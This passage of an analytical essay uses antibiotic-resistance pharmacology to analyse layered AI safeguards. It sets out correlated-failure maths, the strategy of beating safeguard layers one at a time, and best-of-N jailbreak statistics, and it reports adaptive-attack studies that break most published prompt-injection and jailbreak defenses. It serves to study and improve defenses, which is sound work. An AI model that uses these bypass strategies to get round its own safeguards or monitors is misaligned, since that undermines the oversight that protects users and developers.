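where $h$ is the drug's half-life, the time in which its concentration halves. Suppose two drugs both start at 16 times the lowest concentration that suppresses the virus. That leaves each drug four half-lives before it becomes too weak. If the half-lives are 6 and 24 hours, one drug protects the patient for 24 hours and the other for 96. For the three days in between, the patient is effectively on a single drug.

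When only one drug remains, a virus resistant to it can multiply while the ordinary virus still can't. Pharmacologists call the range of concentrations that favours the resistant virus the mutant selection window, and a drug with a long half-life passes through it slowly. Nelfinavir and stavudine lose most of their effect within 24 hours, so a patient who misses doses may soon have only lamivudine left, which fits the order in the trial.

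The other explanation is that some drugs reach more of the body than others. Nelfinavir and stavudine enter the brain particularly poorly, so there may be places where only lamivudine works. A lamivudine-resistant virus could multiply there and spill into the blood, where a test would detect it. It would then need only one more mutation to grow despite nelfinavir too. Because stavudine is weak, that mutation might be enough for the virus to spread through much of the body.

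The team tested both ideas by simulating 1,500 patients on these three drugs for up to ten years. In the model of missed doses, each patient had a fixed probability of skipping a dose and some chance each year of a two-week gap. Resistance usually developed one mutation at a time and began with lamivudine, as in the trial. But almost all of it appeared in the first year. Of the simulated patients who got through that year without resistance, 95.3% kept the virus suppressed for all ten years. By then there were so few viruses that a resistant mutant was seldom present when a patient missed a dose.

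Real patients remain at risk for longer than simulated ones. Among 2,692 people in British Columbia who started triple therapy between 1996 and 2005, the yearly risk of new resistance was highest in the first year but was still above zero after five years or more. The simulation may have underestimated this later risk partly because it assumed patients were equally likely to take any share of their doses, from 0 to 100%, whereas real patients are more often near the top of that range.

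The model of unequal drug reach assumed that every patient took every dose. The virus could live in the main part of the body, in a small brain-like region with lower drug levels, or in a tiny sanctuary that no drug reached. The model produced resistance year after year, one mutation at a time and in a regular order, but only to lamivudine. So little nelfinavir and stavudine entered the brain-like region that resistance to them slowed the virus's growth there more than it helped. The model therefore can't explain the 43 patients in the trial whose virus also resisted nelfinavir, unless the body has other regions with a different mix of drug levels.

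Some direct evidence also counts against the half-life explanation, at least for NNRTIs. These drugs remain in the body for a long time, so a patient who stops all three drugs at once has only the NNRTI left for a while. Doctors can prevent this with a staggered stop, in which the patient keeps taking shorter-lived drugs until the NNRTI has gone. Feder and colleagues cite a study of such stops within SMART, a trial of treatment interruptions. Staggering made no difference to the risk of resistance, though it should have reduced it if the leftover NNRTI was the cause.

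The study was observational, so it doesn't settle the matter. Pennings has proposed another explanation, that the virus multiplies during any interruption and accumulates mutants, which have an advantage once treatment resumes. A staggered stop wouldn't prevent that. Drugs do differ in half-life and reach, and both differences can produce resistance in models, but nobody has shown how much of the resistance in patients comes from either.

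Drug levels also vary within the body in tuberculosis. Feder and colleagues cite evidence that drugs are often less concentrated in granulomas, the clumps of immune cells that form around the bacilli, than in the blood. Some drugs reach especially low levels in lung cavities. Since not every patient has cavities, the best combination may differ between patients.

### Fixing the partner drug

The other arm of the same HIV trial suggests a remedy. Its 326 patients also took lamivudine and stavudine, but instead of nelfinavir they took lopinavir with ritonavir, which keeps lopinavir in the body for longer. Within two years, 19 of them (6%) developed resistance, a rate about three-quarters lower than in the nelfinavir arm. *Genetic Barriers to Resistance and Impact on Clinical Response* breaks the results down by drug.

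| Patients whose virus became resistant to | Nelfinavir arm (327 patients) | Lopinavir arm (326 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Lamivudine | 79 | 19 |
| The protease inhibitor (nelfinavir or lopinavir) | 43 | 0 |
| Stavudine | 9 | 0 |

Both arms took lamivudine, but resistance to it was about four times as common in the nelfinavir arm. The other arm's partner drug was evidently better at preventing lamivudine resistance.

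Feder and colleagues point out that lopinavir both lasts longer than nelfinavir and reaches useful levels in the fluid around the brain. Either property would make the virus less likely to be exposed to lamivudine alone. Lopinavir may also have suppressed lamivudine-resistant virus better, even in places that nelfinavir reached. Von Wyl and colleagues describe protease inhibitors boosted with ritonavir as more potent than unboosted ones, and a virus usually needs several mutations to resist them. The trial can't separate these three explanations.

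If effective monotherapy is the cause, resistance appears first to the drug that lasts longest or reaches furthest, not to the weakest or shortest-lived one. The longer-lasting or further-reaching drug ends up working alone, so resistance to it is the first to give the microbe an advantage. The way to prevent lamivudine resistance is then to improve the other drugs. If AI safeguards behave similarly, repeated jailbreaks of a model's refusal training could be a sign that the classifiers around it are missing from some access routes. Extending the classifiers to those routes might then help more than retraining the model.

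### Missed doses and weak doses

The timing of missed doses can matter more than their number. *Two-Drug Antimicrobial Chemotherapy* (Ankomah and Levin, 2012) measured how pairs of antibiotics kill *Mycobacterium marinum*, a relative of the tuberculosis bacillus that is safer to work with, and used the measurements to simulate treatment with three of the pairs. In the simulations, about 1 bacterium in 1,000 initially resisted each drug, and none resisted both.

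They simulated several kinds of poor adherence. Some patients skipped doses at random, and others repeatedly took four doses and then skipped three. A third group followed what the researchers call a thermostat pattern, stopping treatment when the fast-growing bacteria fell below $10^4$ per millilitre and restarting when they rose above $10^6$. This imitates people who stop treatment when they feel better and resume when they feel ill. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 runs in which doubly resistant bacteria emerged within 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

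| Doses taken | Rifampicin + amikacin | Clarithromycin + moxifloxacin | Clarithromycin + streptomycin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 10% skipped at random | 1.2% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| 20% skipped at random | 1.4% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| Four taken, three skipped | 1.7% | 5.2% | 5.8% |
| Thermostat | 100% | 1.3% | 1.7% |

Rifampicin with amikacin was the most effective pair, and under most patterns it was also the least affected by missed doses. Skipping 43% of doses on a fixed schedule only doubled the risk. Under the thermostat pattern, however, double resistance emerged in every run. The drugs worked so well that patients soon felt better and stopped taking them, and this cycle repeated. During each break, the singly resistant bacteria multiplied without any drug to suppress them, until some acquired the second mutation.

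The low thermostat figures for the other two pairs are misleading because those drugs never brought the bacteria below $10^4$, so the simulated patients never stopped taking them. The 100% figure depends on the thresholds and other values that Ankomah and Levin chose, and they present it as a possibility that deserves attention, without claiming it happens in patients. Thermostat patients may also have skipped more doses in total. Even so, the difference between 1.7% and 100% is large enough to suggest that an adherence percentage alone is a poor guide to the risk.

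The choice of drugs also matters in real patients. Von Wyl and colleagues studied 314 people in Switzerland who had taken a resistance test while on HIV treatment. About 85% reported taking at least 95% of their doses. New resistance mutations appeared in 34.6% of those on an NNRTI and 9.2% of those on a boosted protease inhibitor. In the NNRTI group, the share rose from 29% among patients who reported perfect adherence to 43% among those at 95–99% and 50% among those below 95%. The corresponding shares for boosted protease inhibitors were 9%, 6% and 14%, with no clear trend.

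These percentages don't apply to everyone on treatment, because doctors mostly order resistance tests when they find virus in the blood. Patients also reported their own adherence, and some who reported perfect adherence probably overstated it. When the researchers analyzed only patients with a better-documented treatment history, the large difference between the two kinds of drug remained, but the link between adherence and NNRTI mutations was no longer apparent, possibly because there were fewer patients.

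Better adherence doesn't always reduce resistance. Von Wyl and colleagues cite an earlier mathematical model of unboosted protease inhibitors in which resistance was most likely at 87% adherence, and only modestly less likely when patients took every dose. At 87%, there is enough virus for mutants to appear and enough drug to favour them. When a patient takes very few doses, resistant virus has little advantage, but the infection goes largely untreated.

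Long-acting drugs could reduce missed doses, which are common: patients typically take only 50% to 75% of the doses prescribed for long-term treatment. One HIV combination now comes as an injection every four or eight weeks. In *The risk of drug resistance during long-acting antimicrobial therapy*, Nande and Hill (2022) modelled drugs that last longer but have the same average, highest and lowest effect between doses. They found that the risk of resistance could rise, fall or stay about the same. For infections such as HIV that persist in dormant cells, a longer interval made no difference if the drug still suppressed the ordinary virus just before the next dose. Otherwise, it raised the risk by giving the virus more time to multiply and mutate.

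A patient can also take every dose and still get too little of one drug. After the British trial that combined streptomycin with PAS, the Medical Research Council compared PAS doses of 5 and 20 grams a day. Kerantzas and Jacobs report that the treatment worked clinically at both doses, but after five months 41% of patients on the lower dose had streptomycin-resistant bacilli, compared with 7% on the higher dose.

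An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the reproduction number $R$, here counted in bacilli, is 2 without treatment, and streptomycin cuts it by 90%. A high dose of PAS cuts it by 60% and a low dose by 30%.

| | With high-dose PAS | With low-dose PAS |
|---|---|---|
| $R$ for ordinary bacilli | $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.08$ | $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.14$ |
| $R$ for streptomycin-resistant bacilli | $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$ | $2 \times 0.7 = 1.4$ |

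Both doses clear the ordinary bacilli quickly, so the patient improves either way, but only the high dose stops the resistant ones. A doctor who watched the patient's symptoms for the first few weeks would see little difference between the treatments. A weak safeguard behind a strong one could be misleading in the same way. It would look adequate in routine tests, and its weakness would show only after someone got past the strong one.

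Low doses may be worse than this calculation suggests, because it assumes the drugs act independently. Ankomah and Levin tested all ten pairs of their five antibiotics. When each drug was below the concentration needed to stop growth on its own, every pair was less effective than independence would predict. At higher concentrations, some pairs did slightly better than predicted and others slightly worse. The researchers suggest that weak doses may trigger protective stress responses in the bacteria without doing enough damage to kill them.

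### Infections where a second antibiotic hasn't clearly helped

For many bacterial infections, there is little evidence on whether combining antibiotics increases or reduces resistance. Siedentop, Kachalov and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of combining antibiotics on resistance*, searched for every trial that had compared more antibiotics with fewer and tested for resistance before and after treatment. They found 42 trials and could pool 29 of them, with 5,054 patients. The odds of acquiring resistant bacteria were 1.23 times as high with more antibiotics, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.68 to 2.25, which is compatible with either substantial benefit or substantial harm.

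The average also combines results from very different infections. More antibiotics reduced the odds of resistance by 86% for *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium that causes ulcers, and by 82% for a group of bacteria related to the tuberculosis bacillus. For *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which often infects the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, the odds were 3.4 times as high with more antibiotics, although the interval (1.03 to 11.43) only just excludes no effect. The average includes no data on tuberculosis itself, because only two trials qualified and the researchers had to exclude both when no patient in either had acquired resistance.

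Much of the uncertainty comes from the trials' design. Only nine of the 42 explicitly defined resistance as an outcome, and most were too small to detect even a halving of the odds. In nearly half, the two groups had no antibiotic in common, so any difference could come from the particular drugs rather than their number. Some patients may also have received a drug that never worked against their infection, which would leave them on monotherapy from the start.

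The result also depends on which resistance the researchers count. A patient on two drugs can develop resistance to either, so counting all resistance puts the combination at a disadvantage. When Siedentop and colleagues counted only resistance to drugs that both groups had taken, the odds of resistance were 61% lower with more antibiotics (odds ratio 0.39, interval 0.18 to 0.81). This is the fairest test of whether a second drug protects the first, and it favours combinations. But patients on more antibiotics were more likely to have their treatment changed because of side effects. The extra drugs also act on harmless bacteria elsewhere in the body, where they may favour resistance that later spreads.

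Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Ceftazidime–avibactam monotherapy versus combination therapy for carbapenem-resistant Gram-negative bacterial infections*, reanalyzed 25 observational studies of some of the most resistant hospital infections. The studies covered 2,676 patients, most of them in intensive care. All received ceftazidime–avibactam, an antibiotic paired with a compound that shields it from bacterial enzymes, and some also received another antibiotic. About a third of patients in each group died within 30 days. Resistance emerged 29% less often with the extra antibiotic, but the uncertainty interval ran from a 58% reduction to a 21% increase. Doctors chose who got the extra drug and may have given it mainly to patients they expected to do badly, which could hide a benefit.

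## How much protection is lost when layers fail together or can be beaten one at a time?

A second antibiotic can add much less than simple multiplication predicts, and so can a second safeguard. Call the share of attacks that a layer lets through its miss rate, and suppose that three layers each miss 10%. (This figure and the others in the worked examples below are invented.) If the layers fail independently, all three miss

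$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or 0.1% of attacks. Extra layers look like a bargain on this arithmetic. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail in the same situations, the figure stays at 10%, and the developer would have been better off with the one good safeguard.

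### Layers that miss the same attacks

Most real stacks probably fall between those extremes. For two layers with the same miss rate $p$, the share of attacks that both miss is

$$P = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

where $r$ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if a miss by one layer makes a miss by the other no more likely, and 1 if both miss exactly the same attacks. With $p = 0.1$ and $r = 0.3$, both layers miss 3.7% of attacks, compared with 1% if they were independent. The second layer is still worth having, since the first alone would let through 10%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a version of the formula for unequal miss rates and make the same point. Correlation shrinks the gain from another layer, but some gain remains as long as the new layer blocks anything that the first one admits.

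Layers can fail together even when they share no flaw, because some attacks are harder for every layer to recognize. Suppose 10% of attacks are well disguised, and each layer misses 55% of these and 5% of the rest, or 10% overall. Even if the layers fail independently on each kind of attack, all three miss about 17% of the disguised attacks and about 1.7% of all attacks. That is 17 times the 0.1% obtained by multiplying the three overall miss rates. Bacteria with high mutation rates, called mutators, cause the same problem for antibiotics.

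Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the general rule for two detectors $A$ and $B$ that watch a computer network for break-ins:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = Q_A Q_B + \operatorname{cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

Here $\theta_A(x)$ is the chance that detector $A$ misses a particular attack $x$, and $Q_A$ is its average over all attacks. The covariance is positive if attacks that are hard for $A$ to catch also tend to be hard for $B$. It can also be negative, which is better than independence. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of attack. $A$ misses 2% of the first kind and 18% of the second, and $B$ does the reverse. Each misses 10% on average, but together they miss only 0.36%.

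So developers should look for layers with opposite weaknesses, and having separate teams build them isn't enough. Engineers tried this with ordinary software, hoping that independently written versions of a program would fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini say that claims of independence are "rarely (if ever) correct", and *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of that research by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, also rejects the assumption. In experiments, the versions' failures were strongly correlated, but systems that combined several versions were still much more reliable on average than a single version.

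A weakness common to all the layers does the most damage. Suppose 5% of attacks beat all three layers, perhaps because they are in a language that none of the layers handles well. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the other attacks. All three then miss

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^3 \approx 0.0501$$

or about 5% of attacks, fifty times the independent figure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, makes the same argument about physical safety barriers. When each barrier rarely fails by itself, even a small common cause can account for most of the joint failures.

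In this example, making every layer perfect against the other 95% of attacks would lower the joint miss rate only from 5.01% to 5%. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would barely lower it either. But a fourth layer without that weakness would cut the rate to about 2.5%, even if it missed half of all attacks at random. Dung and Mai therefore recommend that researchers often favour safeguards that fail in different conditions, even over more reliable ones.

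Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, offers a convenient way to express the loss, as the number of independent layers that would give the same protection:

$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln p}$$

where $P$ is the share of attacks that every layer misses and $p$ is the miss rate of each layer (the geometric mean if the rates differ).

| Three layers that each miss 10% | Share that all three miss | Equivalent number of independent layers |
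|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 3.0 |
| Some attacks harder than others | 1.7% | 1.8 |
| 5% of attacks beat every layer | 5.0% | 1.3 |
| Three copies of one layer | 10% | 1.0 |

Losses of this size do occur. Yang found that two AI judges both missed 5.2% of dangerous actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent.

### Bliss independence as a test

Researchers can use Bliss independence, the multiplication rule for independent treatments, to check a real pair of layers for this kind of loss. According to Nyhoegen and colleagues, Chester Bliss proposed it for drugs with different targets in the cell. Under Siegfried Loewe's rule for drugs with the same target, part of one drug's dose can replace part of the other's.

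Critics of Bliss's rule point out that it can indicate an interaction when a researcher means to combine two drugs but adds a second dose of the first by mistake. They consider this a flaw because only one drug is present. For safeguards it is an advantage, because the test should flag layers that duplicate each other. Two copies of a classifier that misses 10% of attacks will together still miss 10%, but multiplying their miss rates predicts 1%, so the test flags the pair.

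To run the test, researchers send the same set of attacks to each layer, record which ones it misses, and compare the product of the miss rates with the share of attacks that all the layers missed. If two layers are independent and each misses 10% of 1,000 attacks, about 10 attacks should get past both. If 37 do, the layers are clearly not independent. With three such layers, only about one attack should get past all of them, and finding none would prove little because the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Testing therefore takes more attacks when the combined miss rate is expected to be lower.

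To measure how often two layers fail together, developers have to test both on the same prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that researchers often attack each layer separately with prompts tailored to it, then count the harmful requests that got past both. A prompt that beats one layer may be useless against the other, so this count doesn't measure how often a single prompt will beat both. Testing on shared prompts also doesn't predict what happens when someone attacks the assembled system, because the layers run in sequence and one may alter the prompt before it reaches the next.

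If a pair of detectors fails the test, the cause could be a shared flaw or a mixture of easy and hard attacks. Littlewood and Strigini suggest evaluating detectors separately for each type of attack, which removes much of the variation in difficulty. In the example with disguised attacks, multiplying the detectors' miss rates works within each type and fails only when the researcher pools the types.

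### Searching for one key or for three

These calculations treat attacks as a fixed list. A jailbreaker, however, keeps trying until something works. Suppose that 1 candidate prompt in 1,000 beats each of three independent layers, and that the attacker learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded. The average number of tries is then

$$1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 = 10^9$$

Now suppose the attacker can find something that beats the first layer, keep it in the prompt, and go on to the second. The average becomes

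$$1{,}000 + 1{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 3{,}000$$

The layers are equally strong in both cases. A fourth layer would multiply the work by a thousand for an attacker who must beat all the layers at once, but would add only a thousand tries for an attacker who can beat them one at a time.

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrates the difference with a safe that has ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need $5 \times 10^{19}$ attempts on average, half of the $100^{10}$ possibilities. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in total. Simon used the example to explain how evolution can produce complicated organisms in a reasonable time. Intermediate forms that survive are like the clicks, because evolution can build on them.

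A microbe resistant to one drug is an intermediate form of this kind. Successive monotherapy, in which the doctor switches to a second drug only after the first has failed, lets that microbe multiply, so the infection can evolve resistance to one drug at a time. When the drugs are given together, the first mutation brings the microbe little benefit, so few microbes with that mutation survive to acquire a second.

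Attackers can work on layers one at a time if they can tell when a prompt has passed one of them, for example because each layer returns a different error message. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* describes an experiment in which a stepwise attack succeeded 71% of the time where conventional attacks had never succeeded. The stepwise attack relied on seeing which layer had blocked each attempt.

Both totals are idealized. The figure of 3,000 applies only if the attacker can work on one layer without undoing the solution to another, as with the dials of the safe. In practice, a string that fools the input classifier might disrupt the guarded model so badly that its answer is useless, and the attacker would have to start again.

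The figure of a billion assumes that no prompt is especially good at beating several layers. Suppose that 1 in 20 of the prompts that beat the first layer also beat the other two. Then 1 prompt in 20,000 beats all three layers, and a blind search takes about 20,000 tries. Even a small overlap can therefore remove most of the protection from having to beat all the layers at once, and hiding which layer blocked an attempt wouldn't restore it.

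### What repeated tries add up to

If each try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If three independent layers together miss 0.1% of attacks, an attacker has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries and a 63% chance in 1,000. With the common weakness, where $p$ is 5%, the attacker has a 40% chance within 10 tries and is almost certain to succeed within 100.

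The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success, that the result of one try doesn't affect the others, and that nobody stops the attacker. An attacker who learns from failures will do better than the formula predicts, and one whose account gets banned after ten tries can't make a hundred.

The chance of success also varies between attacks, which can make repeated tries succeed much less often than the formula predicts. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks of this kind on that 2025 model succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first try. The formula would then predict 38% after 10 tries and 99% after 100, but the actual figures were 33.6% and 63%. Newer models do far better on this kind of test. The Decoder's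 *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of 2.0% after 15 tries against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this slower growth for jailbreaks. They give each harmful request its own chance of success, which stays the same from one try to the next. The easy requests succeed early, and those that remain are mostly hard. For large $N$, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded is approximately

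$$C \times N^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ and $\alpha$ depend on the attack, the model and the set of requests. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests are close to hopeless. Under this rule, each tenfold increase in tries cuts the unsuccessful share by the same factor. For Opus 4.5 that share fell from 66.4% to 37% between 10 and 100 tries. If the pattern held, about 21% would still be unsuccessful after 1,000, though two data points are a thin basis for an extrapolation.

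The method seems fairly reliable. Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries, and their predictions were off by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline. They also found that the attack that works better on the first try isn't always the better one later. Against the model GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that made simple changes to the text of each request was less successful than another attack at first but had overtaken it by the fifteenth try. A developer who measures only the first try could therefore focus on the wrong attack.

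### Why past miss rates can mislead

A miss rate is an average over some mixture of attacks, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that attackers control the mixture. If attackers send only disguised attacks in the earlier example, all three layers miss 17% of them, compared with 1.7% in a test on last year's traffic. If attackers discover the common weakness, they can use it every time, and the 5% becomes 100%. The layers themselves don't change in either case. Streptomycin similarly shifts the mix of bacilli in a patient.

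A safeguard's measured miss rate can depend heavily on which attack the tester chooses. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability. It stopped all 100 prompts that ended in machine-generated gibberish and none of 100 prompts written in fluent sentences. A classifier in the same study was more consistent, blocking between 96% and 98% of prompts for each type of attack. A developer can't tell from a single average whether a safeguard's performance varies this much between attacks.

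The two layers with opposite weaknesses give better protection. They miss 0.36% of each kind of attack, so an attacker gains nothing by switching between them. To do better, the attacker would have to find a third kind that neither layer handles well. Yang cautions that even his better combinations offer no such guarantee, because he tested them on a fixed collection of attacks. Someone who knew a filter's rules could write an action that matched none of them.

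### The argument over defense in depth

Some people think that all this counts against defense in depth as a general policy. The forum post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) argues that an intelligent adversary can probe every layer and aim at its weakest point. A capable enough attacker may get through any number of mediocre layers with very little extra effort. No number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs will stop a government that knows of unpublished software flaws. A limited budget might do more good if it were spent on one very strong layer. Additional layers also make a system harder to reason about and give attackers more components to exploit.

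Suppose one system has a single layer that 1 prompt in 1,000 beats, and another has three independent layers that 1 prompt in 10 beats each. A random prompt has a 0.1% chance of beating either system, and an attacker who must beat all three layers at once needs 1,000 tries on average, the same as for the single layer. But an attacker who can beat the three layers one at a time needs only about 30 tries on average, so the layered system could be more than thirty times easier to break in practice.

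Developers needn't remove existing layers just because attackers can beat them one at a time. If three layers each take 1,000 tries, beating all three still takes three times as long as beating one. The objection to extra layers is strongest when a developer weakens the main layer to add them, much as a doctor with a fixed total dose can end up giving two drugs at doses that are each too low. OscarD accepts that layers can be very useful if their failures are only weakly correlated, even when each has a small chance of stopping an attack. A layer that doesn't stop an attacker may still delay them, use up their resources or raise the alarm.

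The value of that extra work depends on the kind of attack. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of servers that all hold the same data. An attacker who has to guess a separate password for each of $N$ servers needs about $N$ times the effort, but one who finds a back door common to all of them needs hardly any more effort than for a single server.

*Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion about an industrial motor whose sensors report over three encrypted channels. The paper measures an attacker's effort by the number of keys tried. Giving each channel its own key could raise that effort substantially, and an attacker who faces more work may give up or pick another target. Separate keys couldn't make up for a serious weakness in the encryption itself.

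Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much a failed attempt sets an attacker back. If failure has no consequences, an attacker can try thousands of times, and even a joint miss rate of 0.1% offers little protection. If the developer instead bans an account after ten tries, each account has about a 1% chance of success against three independent layers, but a 40% chance with the common weakness. The ban would therefore do little good unless the developer also fixed the weakness.

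## How well do defenses hold against attackers who adapt?

The easiest way to test a safeguard is to send the protected model prompts that have worked as jailbreaks before and count how many still work. Researchers call this a static test because the prompts don't change in response to the defense. But people wrote those prompts to beat earlier systems, and developers often train new defenses on them or on similar prompts. A drug trial would have the same problem if it used only bacteria frozen before the drug existed. The drug could kill every sample and still fail within months in patients, where bacteria keep mutating during treatment.

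Lists of jailbreaks quickly become outdated. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) tried two popular lists and dropped both, because only 0.7% of the prompts on one and 2.2% on the other succeeded against small open models with no added defense. Collecting newer attacks may not help much either. Of the attacks that the team later found against one defended model, only 7% worked when replayed once against a second model behind the same defense. Testing the second model with only those attacks would make it look too safe, because new attacks written for it succeeded within ten tries on 12% to 31% of requests, depending on the defense.

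An adaptive test replaces a fixed list of attacks with a person or program that gets several tries and can tailor the attack to the defense. A successful attack shows that the defense can be beaten, but a failure shows only that this attacker didn't beat it with this budget. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Attacker Moves Second* that the most a defense's developers can hope for is to "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

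### Twelve defenses, mostly one at a time

Nasr's team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defenses against adaptive attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defense, the team picked the attacks it thought most likely to work. One automated attack used the model's internal calculations to choose which words to change, another trained a language model to write better attacks, and a third had a language model rewrite the most promising attempts, using up to 800 queries. The team also ran a competition for human attackers.

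| Type of defense | How it is meant to work | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO) | Adds markers, reminders or instructions to the prompt | 95% or more against all three |
| Training (Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard) | A separate detector checks the text | 90% or more against three, 71% against PIGuard |
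| Secret knowledge (Data Sentinel, MELON) | Runs a hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know about | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task against Data Sentinel, up to 95% success against MELON |

Static tests had badly overstated the protection. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on a fixed set, but the adaptive attack reached 96%. GPT-5 Mini, with no added defense, is an even clearer case. The fixed attacks never succeeded against it, but the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time. Someone with only the static result would have concluded that this model needed no further protection.

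Keeping MELON's design secret didn't help much either. The search beat the defense 76% of the time without information about how it worked, and 95% of the time once the attacking program had the paper and code.

More than 500 people entered the human competition, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants collectively beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the participants together succeeded on all of them, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison somewhat favors the participants, since it sets hundreds of people against one run of one program. The best single participant who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%.

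The defenses did make attacks harder in some cases. In one challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against the undefended model and only 0.4% against the same model behind MELON. In the automated tests, successful searches typically needed 13 queries to beat Gemini 2.5 Pro alone and 46 to beat it behind PIGuard, but the extra 33 queries would do little to deter a determined attacker.

Ten of the 12 defenses target prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were designed mainly against jailbreaks, and the attacks succeeded against them 98% and 100% of the time, respectively. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites an earlier attack that also reached 100% against Circuit Breakers, after three changes to a method from that defense's original evaluation.

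The bigger limitation for judging layered safeguards is that Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defense by itself. These tests were like single-drug trials, and drugs that fail alone can still be valuable in combination, as streptomycin and PAS were against tuberculosis. The results do include a few pairs. Adding the PIGuard filter to MetaSecAlign, a specially trained version of the open model Llama 3.3, reduced the attack success rate from 96% to 64%. But the rate against ordinary Llama with the same filter was 61%, so the special training seems to have added nothing once the filter was there.

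### Ten tries against a layered defense

Bayoumi and colleagues tested a modest combination of defenses on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two open models small enough to run on a home computer. Their layered defense puts markers around the user's message, tells the model to treat the marked text as data, not instructions, and adds a safety reminder. After the model answers, the same model rereads its answer without the earlier conversation and replaces it with a refusal if it looks harmful.

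In the static test, the team tried one prompt for each of 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. In the adaptive test, another small language model wrote the prompts for the same 300 requests, with up to ten tries at each. After each failure it revised its prompt based on the replies, and it stopped at the first success. A separate classifier judged the answers.

| Defense | Qwen, static | Qwen, ten tries | Llama, static | Llama, ten tries |
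|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Markers (spotlighting) | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered defense had the lowest rate in every column, but it also had more false refusals. Most of its advantage came from the check on the answer. On Llama, its lead over the safety reminder under adaptive attack is small enough that it could be due to chance.

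The static test was also a poor guide to which defense to choose. On Llama, the reminder and the markers looked equally good, at 8.0% and 7.0%, but when attackers had ten tries, the markers were about twice as easy to beat as the reminder.

It's useful to compare the 45% with what repeated tries alone should produce. If every try against the layered defense on Qwen had an independent 9.7% chance of success, ten tries would succeed on

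$$1 - (1 - 0.097)^{10} \approx 64\%$$

of requests. The attacker managed 45%, which is what about six independent tries would give. On Llama the same formula predicts 34%, and the attacker managed 11.7%, the equivalent of about three tries. The likeliest reason, as in the Opus 4.5 tests, is that some requests are much harder than others. The attacker's successive prompts may also have been too similar to count as fresh attempts. An attacker that learned a great deal from each failure could have done better than 64%, so the shortfall suggests that this one didn't learn much. It can't rule out some learning, because the hard requests could be hiding it.

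The team tested this more directly in a further experiment on 100 of the requests, hiding Qwen's replies from the attacker and telling it only that each try had failed. The attacker still beat the layered defense on 41 requests, compared with 48 when it could read the replies and 11 in the static test. The difference between 41 and 48 could easily be chance, so most of the rise from the static test came from repeated tries. In this respect the attacker resembled a microbe more than one might expect, because it produced variants without knowing why the previous ones had failed, and a few of them worked.

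The 45% is best read as a minimum. The attacker was a model with 7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and a better one would probably learn more from a refusal. It also had only ten tries, and there are signs that more would have helped. When the team repeated the attack on those 100 requests with different random choices, it again succeeded on 48, but about a quarter of the individual requests changed outcome. If that share applies to the layered defense, around 60 of the 100 requests would fall in at least one of two runs.

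### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

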